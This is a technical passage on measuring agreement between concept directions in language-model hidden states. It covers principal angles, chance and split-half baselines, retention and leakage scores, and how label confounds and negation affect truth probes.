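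Radojičić and colleagues suggest starting from the solution of a simpler method, FOBI. FOBI weights each whitened example by its squared distance from the centre, recalculates the covariance, and takes the eigenvectors. On suitably scaled two-class data in k dimensions, the concept's eigenvalue is 1 + κ/(k + 2) and the others are 1. With κ = −1.41, the concept's eigenvalue is 0.973 when k is 50 but 0.9997 when k is 4,096, so a good starting point also depends on reducing the dimension first.

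One way to choose among the stable components is to rank them by kurtosis. This needs no labels, but it can put the concept last. In the running example, tense has an excess kurtosis of −1.41, below that of the Gaussian nuisance component. Ranking by absolute value helps only a little, because excess kurtosis can't go below −2 but has no fixed upper limit, and the component for "after" in GPT-2 had a value of 298. Liu and Han also found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context to activate, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. Choosing the top components by kurtosis therefore favours detectors for single words and short phrases over broad concepts such as truth.

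Choosing components by labels avoids this problem but makes ICA partly supervised. With 768 components unrelated to the concept and 100 balanced labelled examples, the best component will typically correlate at about 0.33 with the labels and classify about 64% of those examples correctly by chance. Step 5 guards against this error.

Choosing the component that correlates most with the labels also biases the comparison with the probe, even on held-out examples. In whitened coordinates, a component's correlation with the labels is proportional to its cosine with the unpenalised least-squares probe, so the component with the highest correlation is also the one closest to the probe. Reporting afterwards that ICA and the probe agree uses the labels twice, once to fit the probe and once to choose the component. A stricter test is to describe the components from their high-scoring, middle and low-scoring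 examples in ordinary text, choose the one that should carry the concept, and only then calculate its angle to the probe.

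## Measuring whether two estimates agree

In the running example, the probe and the first principal component have a cosine of 0.30. If we change the units of one coordinate without refitting either method, the cosine rises to 0.99, although both methods' scores stay the same for every hidden state. The angle between two estimates therefore means little unless we know which inner product it uses and what the angle between unrelated directions in the same data would be.

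### From two estimates to a list of angles

Suppose one method returns p directions and another returns q. We can compare them in five steps:

1. Choose reading directions or writing directions, and use the same kind for both methods. Multiplying a reading direction by the total covariance T converts it into a writing direction.
2. Express both sets in the same coordinates. If one method standardised the hidden states, divide its reading directions by the standard deviations, or multiply its writing directions by them. A principal component of standardised data therefore has two different versions in the original coordinates.
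3. Remove redundant directions. For class means or the weights of a multiclass probe, subtract the average vector first. Uncentred class means usually have the overall mean hidden state close to their span, so any two concepts will seem to share a direction.
4. Replace each set with an orthonormal basis, meaning perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace. This matters most for ICA, whose directions usually aren't perpendicular. Put the two bases in the columns of A and B.
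5. Compute the singular values of AᵀB, which are the cosines of the principal angles.

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) gives the usual geometric definition of these angles. The first is the smallest angle between any unit vector in one subspace and any unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Two lines have one principal angle, and its cosine is the absolute value of the cosine between their direction vectors.

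### Reducing the angles to one number

The most common summary is the mean squared cosine. With σᵢ for the singular values and r for the smaller of p and q,

overlap = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / r

To measure the overlap between two subspaces, we project unit vectors from the smaller one onto the larger one and average the share of squared length they keep. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses this measure, which is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the larger contains the smaller.

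Subspaces for related concepts often differ in dimension. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for subspaces in which swapping the hidden state's contents changes the answer in the predicted way. The best ones had 8 dimensions for months and 16 for ordinary addition. If the months subspace lay inside the addition subspace, the overlap would be 8/8, or 1. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) divides the same sum by the average of the two dimensions, which would give 8/12, or 0.67. The first score is 1 whenever one subspace contains the other, while the second is 1 only when they are equal, so a paper should report both dimensions along with the score.

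Either summary can hide a single shared direction. Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces have one direction in common and are otherwise perpendicular. Their overlap is 0.1, the same as if all ten principal angles were 71.6 degrees and no direction were shared. If the common direction is the concept and the other nine are noise, both methods have found the concept, but the summary makes their estimates look nearly unrelated.

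The smallest angle alone has the opposite weakness. It reflects only the best match, so it tends to shrink as the subspaces gain dimensions. Kumar and colleagues used it to compare the subspaces of arithmetic quantities, and corrected for this by drawing 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions. For two subspaces to count as agreeing beyond chance, their smallest angle had to be at least 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random pairs' smallest angles. Reporting the whole list of angles is safest, and the list is rarely long.

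### Angles and scores in the running example

For single directions we can also compare the scores. The correlation between the scores of two reading directions w and v is

wᵀTv / √(wᵀTw · vᵀTv)

In the running example, ignoring signs, this gives:

| Reading directions | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and ICA tense component | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe and second principal component | 0.95 | 0.81 |
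| Probe and δ | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Probe and first principal component | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Probe and ICA nuisance component | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| δ and first principal component | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Here "probe" means the unpenalised discriminant.

The probe and ICA's nuisance component have a cosine of 0.67 because both put a large weight on the second coordinate. But in the probe, that weight cancels the nuisance, so their scores are uncorrelated. The probe is therefore more similar to the nuisance component than to the first principal component when measured by cosine, but less similar when measured by correlation.

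A high correlation can also be misleading, because any two accurate classifiers for a concept have correlated scores. The probe's scores and the first principal component's scores correlate at 0.59, mainly because both vary with tense, which accounts for 84% of their covariance. Among examples of the same tense, the correlation is only 0.28. The correlation within classes is therefore worth reporting as well.

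Comparing writing directions raises the cosine between the probe and the first principal component from 0.30 to 0.86, because the probe's pattern is δ and a principal component is its own pattern. The ICA and probe directions still coincide.

### Whitening and other inner products

The ordinary cosine uses the dot product wᵀv. Replacing it with wᵀMv, where M is any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, changes which directions count as perpendicular. With M = T, the cosine of two reading directions is the correlation of their scores. This cosine is also the ordinary cosine after whitening, because T is the identity in whitened coordinates. Whitening reduces the angle between the probe and the first component from 72.5 to 53.8 degrees.

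For writing directions, the matching choice is M = T⁻¹, which also gives 0.59. After whitening, comparing reading directions gives the same result as comparing writing directions.

The correlation also doesn't depend on the coordinates' units. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, both reading directions move close to the first axis and their cosine rises to 0.99, but the correlation stays at 0.59.

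The same idea works for whole subspaces. We can calculate both sets of scores on held-out hidden states and run canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most correlated pair of combinations, then each next most correlated pair in turn. The resulting correlations are the cosines of the principal angles in whitened coordinates. Working with scores also avoids inverting an estimate of T in thousands of dimensions.

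Correlations between scores give the most weight to the directions with the most variance, which can be a serious problem in transformers. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 9,900 and every other coordinate has a variance of 1. Take two unit vectors that each have an entry of 0.1 on the large coordinate and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.01, but their scores correlate at 0.99. Neither cosine nor correlation is enough by itself, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at individual coordinates.

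### Random subspaces

Two unrelated subspaces of dimensions p and q have an average overlap of max(p, q)/d by chance. This is because projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random q-dimensional subspace leaves an average squared length of q/d, and the overlap averages this squared length over the smaller subspace's basis. For two k-dimensional subspaces, the chance overlap is k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) also states.

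Correcting for chance matters most for large subspaces. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders from five random seeds and compared the span of one cluster of features between runs. In GPT-2, the cluster spanned 455 of 768 dimensions, and the overlap was 0.683, compared with 0.592 expected by chance. In Pythia 6.9B, it spanned 114 dimensions, and the overlap was 0.274, compared with 0.029 by chance. If we rescale the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, GPT-2 gets 0.22 and Pythia 0.25.

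Random low-dimensional subspaces of a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives their average principal angle as about 88.7 degrees in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions. Almost any relationship between two subspaces would make the angle smaller than that.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measures the overlap between "persona" subspaces estimated from different domains. Nadaf ran Qwen 2.5 14B on the same response under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The differences in hidden states gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, such as code and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120.

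The number is less impressive beside the others in the same paper. Contrasts in writing style gave subspaces that overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801. The shared persona and style subspaces, with eight dimensions each, overlapped by 0.182, which is about 116 times chance. Nadaf still treats these two as mostly distinct, because 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace and 0.182 is below a limit of 0.30 set in advance. This sensible reading relies on the size of the overlap and on comparisons with other concepts, and makes almost no use of the multiple of chance. The multiple also depends on whether overlap is summarized by the squared cosine or the cosine, since 657 times chance for the squared cosine is only 26 times chance for the cosine.

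### Random directions with the data's covariance

Uniformly random directions are too easy a comparison because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose we draw two vectors u and v from a Gaussian with covariance T. On average, (uᵀv)² is the trace of T², and the product of the squared lengths is the squared trace of T. The mean squared cosine is therefore roughly 1/D, where

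D = (trace of T)² / (trace of T²)

D is the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. D equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if the data lie on a line.

If d is 8,192 and D is 100, random directions drawn to match the covariance typically have a cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.011 for uniformly random ones. A measured cosine of 0.15 is then nearly 14 times the uniform level but only 1.5 times the covariance-matched level.

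This baseline comes from neuroscience. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaches. They ran PCA on each phase and found that the top ten movement components captured close to none of the preparatory variance, as a fraction of the most that any ten dimensions could capture. Since subspaces in a large space are often nearly perpendicular by chance, they also drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings. These were more closely aligned than the real subspaces, so the dimensions used in the two phases were more separate than chance would explain.

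Their alignment index depends on the number of components k. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out that the index is always 1 when k equals the number of neurons and can be low at k = 1 even if the two conditions share other dimensions.

In language models, a few huge coordinates can make this baseline useless. With one coordinate of variance 9,900 among 4,096, D is about 2. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) drew random directions with the covariance of the hidden states and reports the 95th percentile of the cosine between them. It was 0.26 in OLMo 3, 0.90 in a Llama model and 0.995 in a Qwen model. In Qwen, the mean differences for two distinct contrasts, "ethics" and "moral", had a cosine of 0.90. Random directions in that model often have a higher cosine, so 0.90 does not show strong agreement.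 The paper's main remedy is to standardise every coordinate, leaving out the tokens with massive activations, and then recompute both the directions and the baseline.

The total covariance T includes the variance due to the concept, so random directions drawn from it lean toward δ and make the baseline too strict. Drawing them from the within-class covariance Σ avoids this. If a method can only return directions inside a smaller subspace, as with ICA after PCA has reduced the data to 50 components, the random directions should come from that subspace too. The mean squared cosine between two such directions is at least 1/50, however large d is.

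### Shuffled labels as a floor

A more direct way to find the floor is to shuffle the labels, run both methods again, and compare the results. This floor includes each method's own bias. With shuffled labels, the difference of means behaves like a random draw with covariance T, which connects this test to the previous one. An unpenalised probe instead favours directions along which hidden states barely vary, because it divides by the variance.

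Both methods have to use the same shuffled labels in each run, because they used the same labels in the real comparison. Shuffling separately for each method would miss the agreement that comes from sharing labels. In the running example, with a large sample, δ and the unpenalised probe have a cosine of 0.74 with the real labels. That is high compared with the cosine between uniformly random directions in a high-dimensional space, but shuffled labels usually give a higher one. The cosine is at least 0.73 for every shuffle, with a median of 0.83.

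For contrast pairs, the equivalent of shuffling is to flip the sign of each difference at random. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses this as one of three baselines for steering vectors, along with uniformly random directions and random directions within the top eight principal components. It warns that the sign-flipped vectors can remain aligned with the original. If every pair has nearly the same difference δ, the sum with random signs is much shorter than the sum without sign flips, but it lies along almost the same line. In the running example with closely matched pairs (a correlation of 0.9 between the nuisance parts), half of the sign-flipped vectors lie within about 12 degrees of δ. For such pairs, sign flips therefore test the length of the mean difference far better than its direction.

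*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses subspaces from independently trained models as another baseline. There is no reason to expect their coordinates to correspond.

### Split halves as a ceiling

Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other better than each agrees with itself. To measure this ceiling, divide the examples into two halves, fit each method to each half, and calculate the cosine between its two answers. If sampling noise is the only reason for the difference, and the noise in one half is unrelated to everything in the other, then

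cos(A₁, B₂) ≈ cos(A, B) · √(cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂))

where the subscripts mark the halves and A and B are the directions that the two methods would find with unlimited data. Dividing by the square root gives an estimate of how well the methods would agree without noise. The cosine on the left has to compare different halves, because noise common to both estimates would otherwise raise it.

Said and colleagues found that estimates of δ for sentiment in Yoruba from two halves of the data had a cosine of at most 0.40. Even an estimate from a second method with no sampling error would therefore be expected to have a cosine of at most √0.40, or about 0.63, with one of these estimates. A cosine of 0.5 between the two methods would be fairly good agreement here, though it would be poor in a large dataset.

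The halves should differ in whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. Said and colleagues split by topic, which is stricter than splitting individual sentences at random. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) bootstrapped its data and found that its behaviour subspaces were stable and far above a random baseline. But bootstrap samples share many examples, so they give a higher ceiling than separate halves. Rerunning an algorithm from different random seeds gives an even higher ceiling, because the data don't change at all.

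### Cosines with a common reference

Published comparisons of all the methods on the same concepts are rare. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, extracted concept vectors in several ways to test whether a model trained to detect steering would recognise them. They report how each vector compares with the difference of means, but not how the vectors compare with each other:

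| Method | Cosine with difference of means |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.856 |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 |
| PCA, first component | 0.287 |
| ICA, component with highest kurtosis | 0.287 |
| LDA | 0.241 |
| Random direction | 0.002 |

Two methods' cosines with a common reference limit the cosine between the methods but don't determine it. If A and B have cosines α and β with δ, the cosine between A and B lies within √((1 − α²)(1 − β²)) of αβ, and the same limits apply to averages over concepts. The possible range is −0.25 to 0.74 for logistic regression and PCA, and −0.84 to 1 for PCA and ICA. So we can't infer from the matching values of 0.287 that PCA and ICA agree, though they may be identical, as they are if ICA keeps only one dimension.

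The limits reveal one disagreement, between logistic regression and LDA. Their average cosine is at most 0.71, even though both would find the discriminant with unlimited Gaussian data. They probably disagree because each concept had only 17 prompt templates. The difference of means compared a single prompt per concept with 152 neutral words, so the table also mixes differences between methods with differences in data.

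### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Instead of measuring angles, we can compare what each subspace lets a classifier do. Naowarat and colleagues define four measures, each of which requires training a new linear probe:

- *Retention* is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace. Ideally, it equals the accuracy on the full hidden state.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy for the concept after the subspace has gone. Ideally, it is no better than always guessing the most common class.
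- *Purity* is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace. Higher is better.
- *Interference* is the error rate for the second concept after the subspace has gone. Lower is better.

The first two measures already separate the methods in the running example:

| Estimate | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 98.9% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 84.1% | 50% |
| First principal component | 74.0% | 86.4% |
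| LEACE | 98.9% | 50% |

LEACE measures tense with the discriminant and removes it along δ, so it matches the better method in each column. ICA's tense component gives the same result if we measure tense with its reading direction and remove it along its writing direction.

Naowarat and colleagues compared five supervised estimators: multinomial logistic regression, LDA, PCA of the class means, the covariance between hidden states and labels, and LEACE. For a binary concept, the covariance gives the line through δ. The researchers used one set of data to estimate the subspace, a second to train the new probes and a third to test them. Reusing the first set would hide any failure of LEACE to generalise.

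Their text data were short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions, each represented by one vector from BERT. Their speech data came from the 11th layer of HuBERT, a transformer trained on audio, with labels for 39 speech sounds (phones) and 40 speakers. Each cell gives retention, then leakage, in per cent:

| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
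| Best possible | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| PCA of class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
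| Random subspace | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |

(Some retention scores are slightly above the "best possible" because probes with fewer inputs can generalise better.)

Logistic regression and LEACE find gender subspaces with equal retention but unequal leakage. Naowarat and colleagues conclude from this that the two subspaces are distinct and that the hidden states hold redundant information about gender. Claims about the structure of a concept may therefore depend on which high-retention subspace a researcher studies.

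In all four columns, LEACE's retention matches LDA's and its leakage matches the covariance estimator's to within 0.1 points, because LEACE reads the concept as LDA does and deletes it as the covariance estimator does.

In the original BERT, the claim about redundancy holds without LEACE, because the line through δ alone retained 99.1%. After BERT was fine-tuned to classify professions, that line retained only 72.9%, while LDA and LEACE each retained 95.9%. LEACE's high retention in the fine-tuned model depends on its reading direction, so it doesn't show that gender can also be read well along the line through δ.

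LEACE also leaked on new data. Its leakage for gender was 58.6%, about five points above guessing, but its leakage for phones was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing. Speakers were hardest, because the subspace was estimated on 40 people and tested on a different 40. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the same data that trained the probes, the leakage disappeared.

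The profession subspaces show why the other two measures are useful. A probe restricted to the covariance estimator's profession subspace predicted gender with an error of 0.8%, presumably because the professions in the data differ in their share of women. Inside LEACE's profession subspace, the error was 26.6%, compared with 46.5% for guessing. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while deleting its gender subspace raised the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The effects differ partly because profession has 28 classes and gender has two.

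Functional measures also need a random baseline. In the fine-tuned BERT, a random subspace of the same size as the profession subspace retained 84.1% accuracy for profession, the same as the full hidden state, so high retention in that model is not evidence that an estimator found a meaningful subspace. Different subspaces can also have equal scores, so these measures can't replace the angles between subspaces.

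Larger subspaces improve some measures and worsen others. With 1,172 speakers for estimation and 40 dimensions, LEACE retained 60.9% and leaked 39.7%. With 500 dimensions, it retained 77.4% and leaked 6.9%, but the phone error inside the subspace fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, which means that much of the speaker subspace's content was no longer about speakers. The geometric comparison also becomes weaker, because two random 500-dimensional subspaces of HuBERT's 768-dimensional hidden states already have an expected overlap of 0.65.

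## How labels and example selection change the estimated direction

Angles and accuracies compare two estimates on a given dataset, but both estimates depend heavily on that dataset. A probe learns whatever separates the examples labeled 1 from those labeled 0, which may include differences in length, topic or wording as well as the concept. PCA and ICA don't use the labels, but the choice of prompts can affect their results just as much.

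### A nuisance variable that correlates with the label

Suppose a concept z and a nuisance variable u, such as sentence length, each have two equally common values, ½ and −½, and both shift the hidden state:

h = m + zδ_c + uδ_n + e

Here δ_c is the effect of changing the concept, δ_n is the effect of changing the nuisance variable, and e is variation unrelated to either. If z and u have correlation r, the average of u is r/2 in the positive class and −r/2 in the negative class. Subtracting the class means gives

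δ = δ_c + rδ_n

The difference of means, δ, therefore contains the nuisance effect in proportion to the correlation. If 65% of the past-tense sentences are long and 65% of the present-tense ones are short, the correlation between tense and length is 0.3, which is easy to overlook. But if the two effects are perpendicular and the length effect is three times as large as the tense effect, this correlation turns δ away from the tense direction by arctan(0.3 × 3), or 42 degrees. The same formula holds for a continuous nuisance variable if δ_n is the effect of a two-standard-deviation change.

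To see what this does to each method, we can add a third coordinate to the running example. Sentence length shifts it by 6, tense has no direct effect on it, and it has its own independent noise with variance 1. The table compares the large-sample estimates when r is 0.3, and then applies the same directions to new data in which r is −0.3:

| Estimate | Direction | Turn caused by the correlation | Accuracy at r = 0.3 | Accuracy at r = −0.3 |
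|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0, 0.9) | 42.0° | 68.4% | 41.6% |
| Least-squares probe, no penalty | (1, −0.9, 0.02) | 0.8° | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| First principal component | (0.11, 0.01, 1) | 6.4° | 65.0% | 35.1% |

The first principal component tracks length with or without the correlation. When tense and length are correlated, the difference of means mixes the two and does worse than guessing if the correlation reverses. The unpenalised probe's direction hardly changes, because tense and length don't match in 35% of the examples, which makes length a poor guide to tense.

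The probe has this advantage only when it is trained on enough mismatched examples. A heavy penalty turns its weights toward δ, and converting the weights into a pattern gives exactly δ, so either step reintroduces the effect of length. When r = 1, no estimator can separate the two variables.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation directly. They generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then repeated sentences with a chosen combination, such as positive sentiment and science, until the two reached the desired correlation. They trained probes on hidden states from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B and measured how well the probes' scores correlated with the true labels. Performance held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, then fell. This fits the calculation above, since if both variables are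 binary and balanced, a quarter of the examples are still mismatched at 0.5 but only 5% are at 0.9. With only a few hundred sentences, performance would probably have declined at a lower correlation. Because the result concerns the probes' scores, it doesn't establish that a difference of means is safe at 0.5.

### Random and systematic label errors

Label errors can be harmless to the direction or very damaging, depending on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a share α of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, but the errors are otherwise random. Each observed class mean is then a mixture of the two true ones, and their difference is

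(1 − α − β)δ

Random label errors shorten the estimated mean difference δ but don't change its direction, even if one class has more errors than the other. The least-squares probe T⁻¹δ also keeps its direction, because the total covariance T doesn't depend on the labels. With 10% errors in each class, δ is a fifth shorter while the sampling noise stays about the same, so a researcher needs about 1.6 times as many examples to estimate its direction as accurately.

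Now suppose that length and tense are uncorrelated, but an annotator marks 20% of the long present-tense sentences as past and 20% of the short past-tense ones as present. Again 10% of the labels are wrong. This time the difference of means is

0.8δ_c + 0.2δ_n

and with a nuisance effect three times as large as the concept's, it turns by 37 degrees. More data doesn't help, and neither does a better probe. Even without any other noise, the least-squares probe responds to a change of length a quarter as strongly as to a change of tense, because length really does help to predict these labels.

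Labels produced by a language model are especially risky because the model's mistakes usually follow patterns. If a model tends to label familiar statements as true, a "truth" direction trained on its labels will also include familiarity. A probe trained on the normalised final hidden state to predict the model's own yes/no answers can also reach perfect accuracy just by recovering the output weights, because the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is a linear function of that state.

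### The negative class, class balance and thresholds

The difference of means depends on the negative class as much as on the positive one. If we replace the negative examples with ones that have a different mean, δ changes by the difference between the two negative means, regardless of the positive examples. Suppose the class means for past, present and future tense form an equilateral triangle. The direction from present to past is then 60 degrees from the direction from future to past. Using an equal mixture of present and future as the negative class gives a direction 30 degrees from both, and other mixtures give other angles. A description of a "past tense" direction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the negative class.

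The overall share of positive examples affects PCA and ICA, but it doesn't affect δ or the direction of an unpenalised probe in a large sample with equal class covariances. The supervised methods depend instead on the share within each topic or format. If two topics are equally common, and 80% of the sentences in one are in the past tense but only 20% in the other, the classes are balanced overall, but tense and topic have a correlation of 0.6.

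Graded concepts such as sentiment need a threshold before a classifier can use them. Let g be the strength of the concept, with a standard Gaussian distribution. If the hidden state moves along a straight line as g increases, the threshold changes only the length of δ. But suppose it follows a curve, moving by g along a vector a and by g² along a perpendicular vector b. With a threshold at t, the gap between the class means of g² is exactly t times the gap for g, so δ points along

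a + tb

If b is half as long as a, a threshold at the average gives the direction a, while a threshold that counts only the top 16% as positive gives a direction 27 degrees away. Mueller and colleagues split three-valued sentiment into separate binary variables for positive, neutral and negative. If the three class means lay on a straight line with neutral exactly in the middle, and positive and negative examples were equally common, the difference of means between neutral and the rest would be zero. A linear probe can find a neutral direction only if the class means are not arranged this way.

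### Transfer between truth datasets

Researchers have tested these effects most thoroughly for the concept of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used fixed templates to write datasets of simple statements about city locations ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. They also made negated versions with "not". They took hidden states from three sizes of Llama 2 at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, because experiments had shown that changing the states in this region changed the model's true-or-false answer. When they ran PCA on states from the last word instead, the top components sometimes separated statements ending in "China" from the others, whether or not they were true.

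The main test was transfer, or training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The topics have almost nothing in common, so this is good evidence that the hidden states share some component related to truth.

Directions transferred much less reliably from statements to their opposites. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For statements about cities, this feature might be how closely the terms are associated, since "Beijing" and "China" are closely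 associated in both a true statement and its false negation. Training on statements together with their opposites brings the feature's correlation with truth closer to zero, and it improved accuracy on the other datasets.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a classifier that sees only short sequences of words from the statements. After training on "larger than" statements, the word-based classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because a big first number makes the first kind true and the second kind false. The published difference-of-means probes were right on 7% of the "smaller than" statements in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model, which is barely better than guessing. The paper concludes that the probes transfer much better than wording, but this overstates the 13B result, because a probe that is wrong 93% of the time has learned something almost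 as tied to the template as the words are.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting likely text. They made 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to an older Llama model. They then trained probes to tell the two apart, so the labels were a binary version of that model's probabilities. These likelihood probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and the model's log probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The correlation for negated translations is −0.89. A probe that works on both kinds of dataset therefore can't be detecting likelihood alone.

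The control rules out only one alternative. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Adding the likelihood direction also steered the 13B model surprisingly well, moving its verdicts on false translations 70% of the way to its verdicts on true ones. But this test used the affirmative translations, where likelihood and truth are nearly the same variable, so it couldn't have separated the two.

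### Why negation reverses a truth probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the explanation into an equation. Let y be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They model the hidden state as

h ≈ μ + y·t_G + y·p·t_P

where μ is the topic's average. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

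The label-correlation formula also applies here, with the product yp as the nuisance variable. In a dataset of affirmative statements, yp has a correlation of 1 with truth, so the difference of means lies along t_G + t_P. In a dataset of negated statements, the correlation is −1 and the difference lies along t_G − t_P. In a balanced mixture, the correlation is zero and the difference lies along t_G.

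We can also calculate what happens when a researcher trains on affirmative statements and tests on negated ones. The gap between true and false negated statements, measured along the affirmative direction, is

2(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe transfers if t_G is the longer vector, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and reverses its answers if t_P is longer. Marks and Tegmark found all three cases over successive layers of the 13B model: city statements and their negations separated first in opposite directions, then in perpendicular ones, and finally in the same direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, an almost complete reversal that could not be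 detected from their accuracy on the training task, and they began to generalise only in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, which is consistent with the differences between model sizes in Llama 2.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares in Llama 3 8B, using the same number of statements from each topic. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data.

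They found nearly the same two directions with PCA. The first component had a cosine of 0.98 with t_G, and the second 0.97 with t_P. But before running PCA, they subtracted each topic's average and then averaged the true and false statements separately, so they had already used every truth label to build the input. These two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw hidden states, and ordinary PCA might well have ranked other directions above them.

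The choice of training data affected how well each method generalised. On unseen topics, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate and the difference of means 92.2%. On 104 answers from role-play scenarios, in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie, logistic regression fell to 79% and the difference of means to 90.5%. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from t_G and a separate polarity direction reached 93.8%. Logistic regression's accuracy on this test also varied between training samples, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the method probably relied partly on features specific to the simple statements.

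*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single direction separates true from false statements in Qwen 2.5 1.5B for facts the model knows, and that further dimensions add no separation. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. After they removed two dimensions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. The number of dimensions therefore depends on which statements a researcher includes, so "the truth subspace" is not well defined unless the dataset is specified.

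### Predicting transfer from the geometry

A direction learned from one dataset generally works on another to the extent that the concept's directions in the two datasets align. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a version of this for a probe trained to distinguish squares from circles in red images and then tested on blue ones. If the two shape directions are perpendicular, the learned direction doesn't help the probe distinguish the shapes in blue images, and if their alignment is negative, the probe gives reversed answers.

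The ordinary cosine between two probes is only a moderate guide to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which its correlation with AUROC on other tasks was 0.59, and reports that a cosine weighted by the covariance predicts AUROC almost perfectly. There is a simple reason. Let w be a probe from any source, and let w′ = Σ⁻¹δ′ be the best probe for the new dataset, whose difference of means is δ′ and whose within-class covariance is Σ. The gap between the new classes along w, in standard deviations, is

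wᵀδ′ / √(wᵀΣw) = cos_Σ(w, w′) · √(δ′ᵀΣ⁻¹δ′)

where cos_Σ is the cosine that uses wᵀΣw′ as its inner product. The last factor is the separation that the best probe would achieve. For Gaussian classes, then, the weighted cosine and the difficulty of the new task determine the AUROC completely. The near-perfect prediction is partly algebra, but it also suggests that real hidden states are close enough to Gaussian for the algebra to work.

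### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

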